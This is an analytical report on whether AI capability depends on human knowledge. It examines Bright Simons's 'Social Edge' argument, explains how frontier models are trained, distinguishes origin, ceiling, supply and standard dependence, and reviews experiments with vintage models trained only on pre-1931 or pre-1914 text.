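# Does AI capability depend on human capability? The argument that machine intelligence is tied to its human sources

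## The claim, and how today's models are made

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text, and it gets its abilities from training on what people have written, made and judged. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Several writers have concluded that machine intelligence therefore comes from human intelligence and would decline if human knowledge declined. This report calls this the dependence thesis. Some who hold it add that a system that depends on people in this way cannot count as autonomous. If the thesis is right, there is a limit to how far AI can go without people, and firms that replace their staff with AI are depleting the human knowledge that AI needs.

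### The argument

The fullest recent statement of this claim is *The Social Edge of Intelligence*, an April 2026 essay in The Ideas Letter by Bright Simons, a researcher and activist who founded the mPedigree Network. Simons imagines a series of models with the same design, each trained on writing from a later period, from the Egypt of 3000 BC to the modern internet. He argues that each model would be smarter than the one before, and only because the society that produced the text had changed. He concludes that a model's intelligence is "a function of the social complexity of the civilization whose language it digested".

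Simons uses "social complexity" to mean the institutions that make people argue, negotiate and plan together, and so use language in more demanding ways. These include the Greek agora, Roman law, the medieval university, the scientific society and the corporation. He draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who argues that human thought grew out of joint activity with shared goals and keeps the form of a dialogue even in private. He also cites Robin Dunbar's finding that primate species with a relatively larger neocortex tend to live in larger social groups. "Every token in a training corpus is a fossil of social interaction," Simons writes. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word.

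In the second half of the essay, Simons turns this into a warning he calls the Social Edge Paradox. If AI capability depends on the complexity of human exchange, and using AI reduces that complexity, then AI's success undermines its further progress. He argues that people are handing their thinking over to AI and that what they write with its help is growing more alike. Firms, he says, are also cutting jobs that consist largely of dealing with other people, starting with the junior posts where future experts learn their trade. He expects a slow narrowing rather than a crash. He criticizes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for never considering in their well-known 2024 essays on the future of AI that the quality of future training data is a social product and can get worse. He advises companies to hire more people into work where they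 deal with one another, and to use AI to help them learn.

Simons is not quite consistent about how strong his claim is. Early on he denies that a model's intelligence is a function of its architecture, its size or the computing power spent on it, and says that "it is not even about the training data". Later he grants that scale, architecture and computing power all matter, but holds that none of them will keep producing gains if human interaction declines. This later version is more careful because it treats human social life as necessary for machine intelligence but not as its only cause, and it is strong enough to support his warning.

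*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) likewise holds that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization and not from better individual brains. But it draws a different conclusion from this history, that developers should use what sociologists know about teams as a blueprint for the next AI systems.

Other sources state the thesis more briefly. At a round table of mechanical engineers in Brazil in November 2025, Americo Scotti asked who will supply the knowledge for the "intelligence" in the medium and long term. In his section of the resulting article, *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, by Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), he adds that AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks, do not change the dependence, since they still rely on methods that human experts worked out. Labourdette (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence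 Needs Us*, presents the thesis as a duty for anyone who publishes, since the quality of AI "depends directly on the quality of our writing". *Model Collapse without Human Intelligence*, a post on a York University website, begins by stating that artificial intelligence "does not sustain itself".

Behind all of these lies an argument that can be set out in five premises.

1. Present AI systems got their abilities from human work.
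2. A learner can do no more than its sources.
3. Without new human work, later systems get worse.
4. So if human knowledge declined, machine intelligence would decline.
5. What depends in this way on something else is not autonomous.

Few writers assert all five. Premise 1 is common ground, and Simons's essay is in large part an elaboration of it.

*Model Collapse without Human Intelligence* states the strongest form of premise 2, that no number of training rounds can raise the "functional information" in a system above the initial human input unless a conscious agent intervenes. The post takes this from William Dembski's "law of conservation of information", which can be roughly illustrated by a search for buried treasure. Suppose a blind search succeeds with a small probability p, and a good map would raise that probability to q. Dembski holds that the probability of finding such a map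 is at most p/q. Searching for the map and then the treasure therefore succeeds with probability at most (p/q) × q = p, and searching first for a guide to the maps does no better. On this view, whatever makes a search succeed must have come from outside it. Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI*, a post about a paper that draws on the philosopher Edmund Husserl, makes a related but milder claim, that language models can extend patterns already in language but lack the contact with the world that lets people form new relations between concepts.

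The usual evidence for premise 3 is model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. Simons and the York post both rely on it. Premise 4 brings the other premises together. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), which examines an economic model of the process, supports premise 4 by arguing that a poorer stock of shared knowledge makes AI less reliable "because the machine ultimately draws on the same collective substrate".

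Premise 5 is about what AI systems are, and a person could accept it without expecting any decline. Microsoft's post describes AI as a derived form of intelligence and warns that people who mistake it for an autonomous mind will trust it too much. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls the discussion of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived".

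Premise 4 states only what would happen if human knowledge declined, and leaves open whether it is declining. Simons's warning therefore needs another premise, the erosion premise, which is that the use of AI is itself making human knowledge decline. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) describes this as a loop in which human thinking affects the quality of data, data quality affects the capability of models, and the models affect human thinking. Morrow (2026), in *The AI knowledge trap*, reports a version for single companies. A model built on past data goes out of date when the world changes, so a firm needs people who know enough to repair it, but heavy reliance on the model erodes that expertise. The erosion premise is independent of the others, because people might be losing knowledge through AI without any harm to the models, or the models might depend on human knowledge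 that is not at risk.

### How a frontier model is made

Whether any of this holds depends a good deal on how developers make a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Companies keep most of their methods secret, but the European Union now requires them to publish a summary of their training data, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully documented open model, describes the order of the steps. Its developers pretrained the model on a very large body of data, ran a shorter "midtraining" stage, extended the model to long documents, and then applied fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The divisions between these stages are partly a matter of convention. *Training Foundation Models with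 a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes much the same sequence and proposes one procedure to cover all of it.

**Pretraining.** A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program computes a penalty from the probability it gave the actual next token. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and moves on to the next token. The developer doesn't program in any grammar or chemistry. The model picks them up because they improve its predictions. For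 example, it can predict the last word of a worked solution better if it follows the steps.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the top bracket on the form, along with over a billion images and over a million hours each of audio and video. Ten trillion tokens are about 7.5 trillion English words, which would take a person some 57,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. The material includes Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected up to May 2026; and private datasets from other companies. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, reports text in the same bracket and lists licensed works, software code and physical texts that the company acquired.

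Training data comes first of all from writers, nearly all of whom wrote for purposes unrelated to AI. Engineers decide which sources to use and what to filter out. Some data also comes from users. OpenAI may train on conversations in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless the user opts out. Anthropic may train on chats that users report or agree to share, and on its employees' use of internal models.

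**Post-training on examples and ratings.** A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write five more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web. Post-training trains the model to do what a user asks. The developer first trains it on example requests with good responses. A primer in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) puts the number of these examples at anywhere from thousands to millions. The training mechanism is the same as in pretraining, but there is much less text and it is chosen more carefully.

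Next, the model writes several responses to one request, and people rank them. Human raters cannot keep up with a training run, so the developer uses their rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a score. The usual method sets these scores so that the difference between two of them reflects the odds that a person would prefer one response to the other. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle of attempt, score and adjustment is called reinforcement learning.

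People are most visible at this stage. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes hiring workers through data platforms to choose between responses and to try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI had experienced professionals create data that represents real office work. People also write general principles for the model to follow. Anthropic's notice on model training describes this method, Constitutional AI, alongside the examples and ratings. In each case, people set the standard for a good response, even where a reward model applies it.

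**Reinforcement learning against a verifier.** The score can come from a verifier instead of an imitation of human taste. A verifier is anything that can tell right output from wrong: a proof checker, a program's tests, the rules of a game, or a human judge. A computer can run the mechanical kinds on millions of attempts. Suppose a model must write a function that sorts a list. It writes sixteen versions, a computer runs the tests, and four pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25, so each passing version is 0.75 above the average and each failing one is 0.25 below it. The training program makes the choices that led to the four passing versions more likely and the choices that led to the other twelve less likely, in proportion to these margins. No person wrote the four passing versions. If all sixteen fail, however, every margin is zero and the model learns nothing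 from the task, so the method needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds.

This way of comparing an attempt with its own group is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report, describes its use in a full system. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding. Each expert learned first from high-quality examples and then through reinforcement learning, scored by reward models built around that field's criteria for success. Finally, the company trained a single model to reproduce the behaviour of all the experts, a step called distillation.

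People supply less of the content at this stage, but they still choose the tasks, write the tests or the checker's rules, and decide what counts as success. The model attempting the tasks has also already been through pretraining. A program can also generate the tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists several projects from 2025, including Enigmata and SynLogic, that generate logic puzzles together with a way to check the answers. In these projects, people's contribution is reduced to designing the generator.

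**Synthetic data** is training data produced by a model or a program instead of by people, and it can be used in any of the stages above. OpenAI names the earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of such data for GPT-6 Astra. It also used specialized models to produce data for subjects, languages and formats where suitable material was scarce, and to write examples for reasoning, coding and safety. Anthropic lists language models, models that handle both images and text, and speech-to-text models as its sources. Some of these were Anthropic models that were never on the market.

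The form defines synthetic data broadly enough to include the output of speech-to-text models. A transcript of a lecture counts because a machine produced the text, even though every thought in it is the lecturer's. A puzzle that a program generated and a checker marked also counts, but it has no human author in the way the lecture does. Most synthetic text probably falls between the two, since it comes from a model that learned to write from people, and engineers decide what to ask for and what to keep. Neither company's summary gives the share of synthetic text, so an outsider cannot tell from the summaries how many of the ten trillion tokens a person wrote.

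## What "depend" and "degrade" can mean

A frontier model can depend on work people have already done or on work they continue to do. A novelist whose book is in the training data need do nothing more, but a company that wants its model to cover next year's news needs somebody to report it. The dependence thesis uses "depend" for both relations. Cunha and colleagues combine several kinds of dependence when they write that AI performance "remains linked to the continued production, validation, and transmission of engineering knowledge". People might stop producing new knowledge but still be able to check and teach existing knowledge, and a machine might need only one of these activities.

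### Four kinds of dependence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Dependence* describes a family of ways in which one thing can need another in order to exist or to be what it is, and contrasts them with causal dependence. Paolini Paoletti's *How Ficta Depend* (2021) sets out two distinctions that Amie Thomasson draws within this family. The first is between historical and constant dependence. A thing depends historically on whatever it needed by the time it began to exist, and constantly on whatever it needs for as long as it exists. Sherlock Holmes depends historically on Arthur Conan Doyle, who invented him, but not constantly, since the character outlived Doyle. The second distinction is between depending on one particular thing and depending on something of a certain kind. Both distinctions are useful for machines. A language model, for example, needed a great deal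 of human writing but almost no particular page of it.

Origin dependence means that a system got its abilities from human sources. The test is whether the system would still have an ability if it had gone through the same training without the human work. A student who outgrows her teacher depends on him only in this way. She would not have become a mathematician without his lessons, but she now proves theorems that he could not, will go on doing so after his death, and can check a proof without him. Origin dependence does not show that an ability can come only from human sources, because the test concerns one system's history and another system might reach the same ability by a different route.

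Ceiling dependence means that a system can never do more than its human sources could. The test is whether the system, given unlimited computing power and practice but no change in its sources, would ever do something the sources could not. A photocopier has this kind of ceiling, since a copy never contains more than the original page. But the page's author did not give the machine its ability to copy, need not write another page to keep it working, and does not have to judge whether the copy matches.

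Anyone who claims that human sources set a ceiling on AI capability has to say what those sources "could" do. In his lecture *Three Worlds*, Popper (1978) observed that the special theory of relativity has important consequences that Einstein did not think of in 1905, and perhaps some that nobody ever will. If the ceiling is what the sources had actually thought, one correct new deduction exceeds it. But a ceiling that includes everything that follows from their thoughts hardly limits anybody.

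Supply dependence means that a system or its successors need a continuing supply of new human work to stay as good or to improve. The test is whether the systems would get worse or stop improving if all new human work stopped today but the old work remained available. A newspaper depends on new events in this way. A mayor who resigns supplies a story, but she did not teach the reporter to write, may know less about why she had to go than the paper finds out, and has no say in whether the report is accurate.

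Standard dependence means that people must supply the goals, rules or judgements by which the system's output counts as right. The test is whether anything would still separate right output from wrong if these were removed and everything else stayed the same. A chess player who learned by playing against herself needs the rules, because without them no position is checkmate, but she does not need an opponent's advice. She may play better than anyone who wrote the rules, and they need not write new ones. The rules define which positions count as checkmate but do not bring them about, so this relation is not really causal.

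Some standards depend on people for longer than others. A computer can apply the rules of chess long after the people who wrote them have died. The standards for deciding which physics papers deserve attention are harder to write down. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, argue that scientists learn what to read and what not to read through long face-to-face contact with other experts, and that language models have no such experience. They grant that models still mostly give mainstream answers, because mainstream work dominates technical writing on the internet. So a model can reproduce the results of past judgements, but it is less clear that it could judge a disputed new paper before any community of experts has done so.

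Origin dependence does not entail ceiling dependence, because a student can outgrow a teacher. The student, the photocopier, the newspaper and the chess player each have one kind of dependence and lack the other three, so none of the four kinds entails another. The fact that AI systems learned from people therefore does not imply that people limit what the systems can do, or that the systems will need new human work next year.

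### Five kinds of decline

The other half of the thesis, that machine intelligence would decline, is just as loose. In his essay in The Ideas Letter, Simons writes that this intelligence will "slowly degrade", that the machines "will slow down when it matters most", and that AI's capabilities are an inheritance that may "eventually run out". Slowing down is different from degrading, since capabilities can improve more slowly without getting worse. The comparison to an inheritance is also misleading, because training a model on a text doesn't use up the text the way spending uses up money.

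"Machines would degrade" could mean at least five things: that a stored model loses ability, that it goes out of date, that its successors are worse than it was, that progress slows or stops, or that people lose the skill to use or check the model.

**"Degrade" could mean that a stored model loses ability.** Training produces a file of parameters, also called weights, and running the model is arithmetic on those numbers. As long as the file is intact and a computer can run it, the same input gives the same probabilities for the next token, apart from small rounding differences, even if people forget what they once knew.

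Companies and volunteers do store models. Anthropic committed in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial* (Alvy, 2026) describes a file-sharing network for models whose weights anyone may download. Its members earn four times the usual credit for holding a model's last remaining copy.

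**A model can go out of date even though nothing in it changes.** In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) define a fact as having drifted for a given model if the correct answer at the latest date in its training data differs from the correct answer now. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, a version of Llama 2 whose data ended in September 2022 named Thomas Tuchel, when the right answer was Luis Enrique.

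Elbadry and colleagues also asked pairs of models with different cutoff dates the same questions, and used a simple classifier to detect signs of outdated facts in each model's internal activity. Across twelve pairs, the model whose data ended before the fact changed scored higher on this measure in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons. Whether an answer is out of date can therefore differ between models asked the same question. The usual measures of a model's confidence did little better than chance at detecting outdated facts, so they give users little warning.

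Only facts that change can drift, and a proof that was sound in 1900 is still sound. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) found that models do reasonably well on questions with stable answers and worse the more recent the answer has to be. Medicine is more exposed than mathematics, and for *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues wrote 721 questions about clinical guidelines that medical societies had revised. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, chose the current advice 71% of the time and the outdated advice 15% of the time.

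Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines got newer, rather than dropping suddenly at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest this may be because newer advice appears less often in the training text. A model can therefore lag behind facts that were in print before its training ended. Giving the models search tools made results anywhere from about 3% worse to about 14% better, so access to fresh text only partly solved the problem for the systems tested.

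Researchers often call this degradation. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on legal question answering, adopts the term "temporal degeneration" for the fall in a model's performance after its release. The model stays fixed while the world changes, so the fit between them gets worse, though a reader could easily take the term to mean that the model itself wears out.

**Successors are worse.** A later model could be less able than an earlier one because it learned from poorer material. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested this with four small models and posts from Twitter. In one version of the experiment, they gave some copies further training on short, very popular posts and others the same amount on long posts that nobody had shared or liked. They then gave all the copies the same brief training in following instructions. On a test of grade-school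 science questions, the version of Llama 3 trained only on the popular posts scored 57.2, against 72.1 for the one trained only on the long posts. More training on better material repaired only part of the damage.

This was a small experiment on one kind of text, and no developer would train a frontier model that way. But it does show that new human writing doesn't guarantee quality. Xing and colleagues still had the original Llama 3, which had scored 77.2, and a company in their position could keep using it. A worse successor does harm only if the older model is gone or if users need something that only the newer one has.

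**Progress slows or stops.** Progress can slow even while every new model is better than the last. To show that it has, one has to compare the actual rate of improvement with the rate that more or richer human work would have produced, which nobody can observe directly. Even a complete halt would leave machines as capable as they are today.

**People lose the skill to use or check the machine.** *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a finding about endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After they had worked with AI for twelve weeks, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, was 21% lower once the AI was removed. The finding measures how well doctors work without the AI, not how well they catch its mistakes. But a doctor who misses more growths unaided is probably also worse at noticing the ones the AI overlooks. The AI is as good as before, but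 patients may get worse care from the doctor and the AI together.

### Three imagined losses

Suppose first that everyone who knows how to build gas lasers forgets it overnight, while all the models and archives remain. The models answer questions about lasers as they did the day before, and their answers go out of date only as parts and materials change. Developers can train new models on the same literature, so the new models need not be worse, although no expert is left to write new examples or rate new answers. Progress stops unless machines can run experiments and judge the results themselves. The immediate loss is to people, who can no longer tell a good design from a plausible bad one.

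People could try to learn the subject again. According to TheCollector's *What Are Karl Popper's Three Worlds?*, Popper imagined a world that had lost its machines, tools and all personal knowledge, but kept its libraries and the ability to learn from them. He thought its people could rebuild civilization. The ability to learn matters because, as Popper said in his 1978 lecture, maps and plans are "valueless for those who cannot read them".

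Gas lasers are a good example because there is evidence of how much their literature leaves out. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a new high-pressure gas laser announced in Canada in 1970. Nobody he had spoken to had made one work from written sources alone, though several had tried. They learned through visits, telephone calls and people who moved between laboratories. Collins later explained in a *Physics Today* Q&A that one detail missing from the articles was that the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. Anyone working from the circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long, and the laser failed. Builders could also overestimate the precision they needed. One laboratory could not shape its electrodes as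 precisely as it thought necessary, while another used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

A model trained on those articles would have the same gaps. The overnight forgetting would leave the model unchanged, but it would leave no experts to fill those gaps from experience. The loss need not be permanent, since Collins allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the device without any literature. He also thought the early articles served mainly to claim priority, so an older field would probably leave a fuller record.

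Suppose that human knowledge declines over a century, while developers keep retraining their models on whatever people then write. A model saved in the first year keeps its abilities, but its facts go out of date. Developers then have to choose between an able model with old facts and a newer one that learned current facts from poorer writing. Machines could get worse in this case, and how much worse would depend on what people had lost. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* distinguishes facts, skills, an understanding of causes, and the capacity to learn and judge, and argues that AI affects them very differently. People who have forgotten many facts but kept their judgement can still pick out good texts for training, while those who have lost their judgement may not notice that the new model is worse. Developers could use old tests with known answers to detect a decline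 on old questions, but not on new ones.

The developers in this case are also making an odd choice, since they could train on the archive and add only the new facts from recent writing. That would protect most of the old abilities, but progress would still slow unless machines made new discoveries themselves.

In the last case, the archives and old models disappear as well, so a new model can learn only from what the remaining people know and write. All the kinds of decline can follow except the first, and that exception hardly matters because the stored models no longer exist.

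Partial losses of this sort already happen. RIMPA (2026), an Australian association of records managers, lists obsolete file formats, storage failures and accidental deletion among the causes. Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) discusses reports that The Guardian, The New York Times and Reddit are restricting the Internet Archive's access to their pages, largely because they fear that AI companies will take the material from there. heise online's *Humanity's Memory*, by contrast, describes a project by the Internet Archive's Swiss foundation and the University of St. Gallen to archive AI models themselves. A total loss would mean losing every copy, which a war or long neglect could cause without any earlier decline in what people know. Such a decline could contribute, though, because people have to maintain the storage, computers and power supply.

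Saved weights and archives don't get worse when people become less able, so the simplest version of the thesis fails. The thesis is much stronger if it claims that AI depends on people for what storage cannot provide: better successors, facts about a world that has changed, and judgement on questions that nobody has settled. Each kind of dependence has to be assessed with different evidence.

| Kind of dependence | Evidence that bears on it |
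|---|---|
| Origin | What a system can do when its developers leave out some or all human work, for example everything written after a certain date |
| Ceiling | Correct results that none of the human sources had reached, and proofs about what a learner can get from its data |
| Supply | How successive models do when developers withhold new human work or replace it with machine output, and how much new work developers still buy |
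| Standard | Who wrote the goals, rules and tests, how far a verifier can work without people, and who notices when it is wrong |

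## Models trained only on the writing of an earlier age

In The Ideas Letter, Simons uses a thought experiment about a series of models to explore how a model's capability depends on its human sources. The first is trained on every temple library, building plan and ledger in Egypt and Mesopotamia around 3000 BC. He thinks it could predict floods and draft official letters but could not reason by syllogism, whereas a model trained on the writing of Athens in 300 BC, including Aristotle and Euclid, would reason logically. Later models are trained on the writing of Rome, Baghdad, Florence and finally the modern internet, and he describes each as "qualitatively smarter than the last".

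Nobody has run this experiment, and too little writing survives from the earliest periods to run it. Even the complete libraries of ancient Egypt would have held far less text than the web, so the models in the chain would differ in the amount of their training data as well as in the society that wrote it. Simons also expects the Florentine model of 1500 to handle probability, although historians usually date the mathematics of probability to letters that Pascal and Fermat exchanged in 1654. A model that worked out probability from the books of 1500 would have gone beyond its sources, which would count against the dependence thesis.

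A fair test would change only the date of the training text and keep its amount and legibility, the architecture, and the computing power the same. Researchers have come closest with vintage language models, which are trained only on text written before a chosen date. Some of the interest in these models comes from people who test forecasts, because a model trained on accounts of the 1929 crash can't be credited with predicting it.

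### Talkie and its modern twin

The best comparison comes from *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). Its model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels.

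Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation, but trained it on FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed, so the two models processed about the same amount of text and differ mainly in where it came from.

On average, Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Many of the questions concern things that nobody knew in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. On basic language understanding and numeracy, the two models performed about equally well.

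At least some of the remaining gap comes from bad scanning. All of Talkie's training data began as print, and the software that turns page images into text makes many mistakes. In a scanned passage from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, stray brackets and carets break up the words so badly that a reader has to guess some of them. Levine and colleagues trained models on machine-scanned and human-typed versions of the same old texts, and tested them on 63 evaluations. For the same amount of computation, the scanned text gave only 30% of the learning efficiency of the typed text. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI scanners are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the old pages, so the model no longer learns only from the writing of its period.

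The old texts also differ from the web in the subjects they cover. Levine and colleagues suspect that this and the scanning errors together explain why Talkie falls short on some tests, but they have not measured how much each contributes. The twin comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap, if any, exists because people in 1930 thought less well.

The experiment shows that origin dependence varies with the ability. A model learns about television or penicillin only if its training text includes writing about them. But it can apparently learn to follow English prose and handle simple numbers about as well without any writing from the last 95 years. For these abilities, a model needs a large body of human writing, but not from any particular age. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it could learn them without human writing.

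Simons could reply that 1930 is too recent, because most of the institutions on his list, including universities, scientific societies and corporations, already existed. But he also lists the social internet, and the near-equal scores on language and numeracy show no benefit from it. However, these tests are elementary, and a model of Talkie's size may be too weak to show whatever a more complex society adds to how people argue.

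Levine and colleagues looked for abilities that Talkie's sources could not have taught directly. They tested pairs of vintage and modern models on Python, a programming language from 1991. Each model saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, although the share they solved rose slowly with model size. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one problem, the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. Talkie copied the line from the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

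Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but one changed character is weak evidence for that. Still, if the filtering worked, Talkie could hardly have learned to make that change from programs in its training data, because nobody had written any yet. The examples in the prompt supplied the Python, and older mathematics may have supplied the idea of undoing an addition by subtracting.

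The filtering missed some modern text. An earlier version of Talkie with 7 billion parameters learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and the larger one learned some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. Such facts get in when a library catalogues a modern book under the wrong date, or when an old book carries a modern introduction. Post-training added more modern influence. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, but then used one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge Talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this process, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in numbered lists, in the style of a modern website.

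The leaks do not seem large enough to explain the main results. Levine and colleagues measured the probability Talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. It assigned lower probabilities to events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, as one would expect if its training data contained little about them.

### Is it the date or the size?

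Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care over leaks. They trained their 7.24-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, for about two and a half passes over 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913. To teach it to answer questions, they used only responses whose vocabulary came from the old documents, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

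Some later facts still got into the training data. Libraries often file a journal under the year it began, so a series founded before 1913 can bring in volumes from decades later. Luo and colleagues traced the model's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a source of this kind. But when they tested the model on 1,168 events from after the cutoff, it showed real knowledge of fewer than 1%.

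They also compared several vintage models on the same tests. The table shows the percentage each model got right on easier grade-school science questions and on a test of picking the most sensible continuation of a short description, often of an everyday activity. Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

| Model | Date of training text | Parameters (billions) | Science | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
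| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 | 30.3 | 25.9 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.3 | 33.9 | 28.2 |
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 | 43.3 | 36.1 |
| Talkie | up to 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 65.9 |

The five vintage models' scores rise with every later cutoff date, which fits Simons's chain, but the dates alone may not explain the rise. The models also get larger from 1900 on, and Talkie had nearly five times as much text as TypewriterLM. The one exception is Mr. Chatterbox, which did slightly better than TimeCapsuleLLM despite being much smaller. Its later date might explain that, but so might cleaner or more varied text.

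The results of the two modern models are harder to dismiss. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, beat TypewriterLM on both tests with about a fifth of the parameters. Modern text must have helped GPT-2 XL, whether through the text's content, its legibility or its resemblance to the tests, which are in modern English.

Luo and colleagues checked the last of these possibilities. They took the continuation test, removed questions that needed modern knowledge, and had a Claude model rewrite about 2,000 of the rest in nineteenth-century prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". Removing the modern topics had little effect on the scores, but changing the style had a large one. Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while Talkie rose about a point to 52.3%, which narrowed the gap between them from 15 points to less than two. GPT-2 XL's lead over TypewriterLM shrank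 from 12 points to about one.

The rewriting may have made some questions awkward or ambiguous, which would lower the modern models' scores for reasons unrelated to their familiarity with the wording. The result also comes from a single test of common sense, and Talkie is three times the size of Qwen3-4B. Even so, it suggests that much of the apparent difference in intelligence was due to familiarity with the wording. An experiment on Simons's chain would have to test each model in the language of its own period, or it would tend to favour the later models.

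The training text also limits what a vintage model can show about a society. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from Harvard's library collections, so the model learned from what one American university chose to keep. Múlt-kor's *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports a critique by Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack, who found serious methodological and historical distortions in Talkie. Simons's theory is about how people in a society reason together, and most of that reasoning left no printed record.

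Larger models would help to separate the effect of a model's size from that of its training text's date, but none seems to have appeared since Talkie. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they were training a successor at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT. The project's model list, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, contains only models of the original size.

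Recent work has moved towards other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does something similar for classical Chinese. Wilkowski (2026), in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?*, argues that there is still too little ready-to-use historical text to train very large models. No one can add to the writing of a past period, so larger training sets depend on scanning more of what survives.

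### The 1911 test

Vintage models could also show whether a machine can go beyond what its sources knew. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system that could do this would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. In Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO*, he says that today's systems "clearly would not be capable of doing that".

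A model that discovered general relativity would refute ceiling dependence, since none of its sources had reached that result. It would still show origin dependence, because it would have learned its physics from people. Failure would be harder to interpret. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to discover general relativity, and a model might fail because it was small or had learned from badly scanned text.

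Asking an ordinary modern model to rediscover relativity would prove little, because its training data contains the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters was given two rival accounts of a finding, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's, and had to pick the one that reinterpreted it. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names in place, but only 48% of the time with neutral names, which is no better than chance. Relativity was the only case it still got right every time, probably because its central formula is recognizable even when the symbols are renamed. The test covered only five cases and one fairly small model, but recall explains these results better than insight does.

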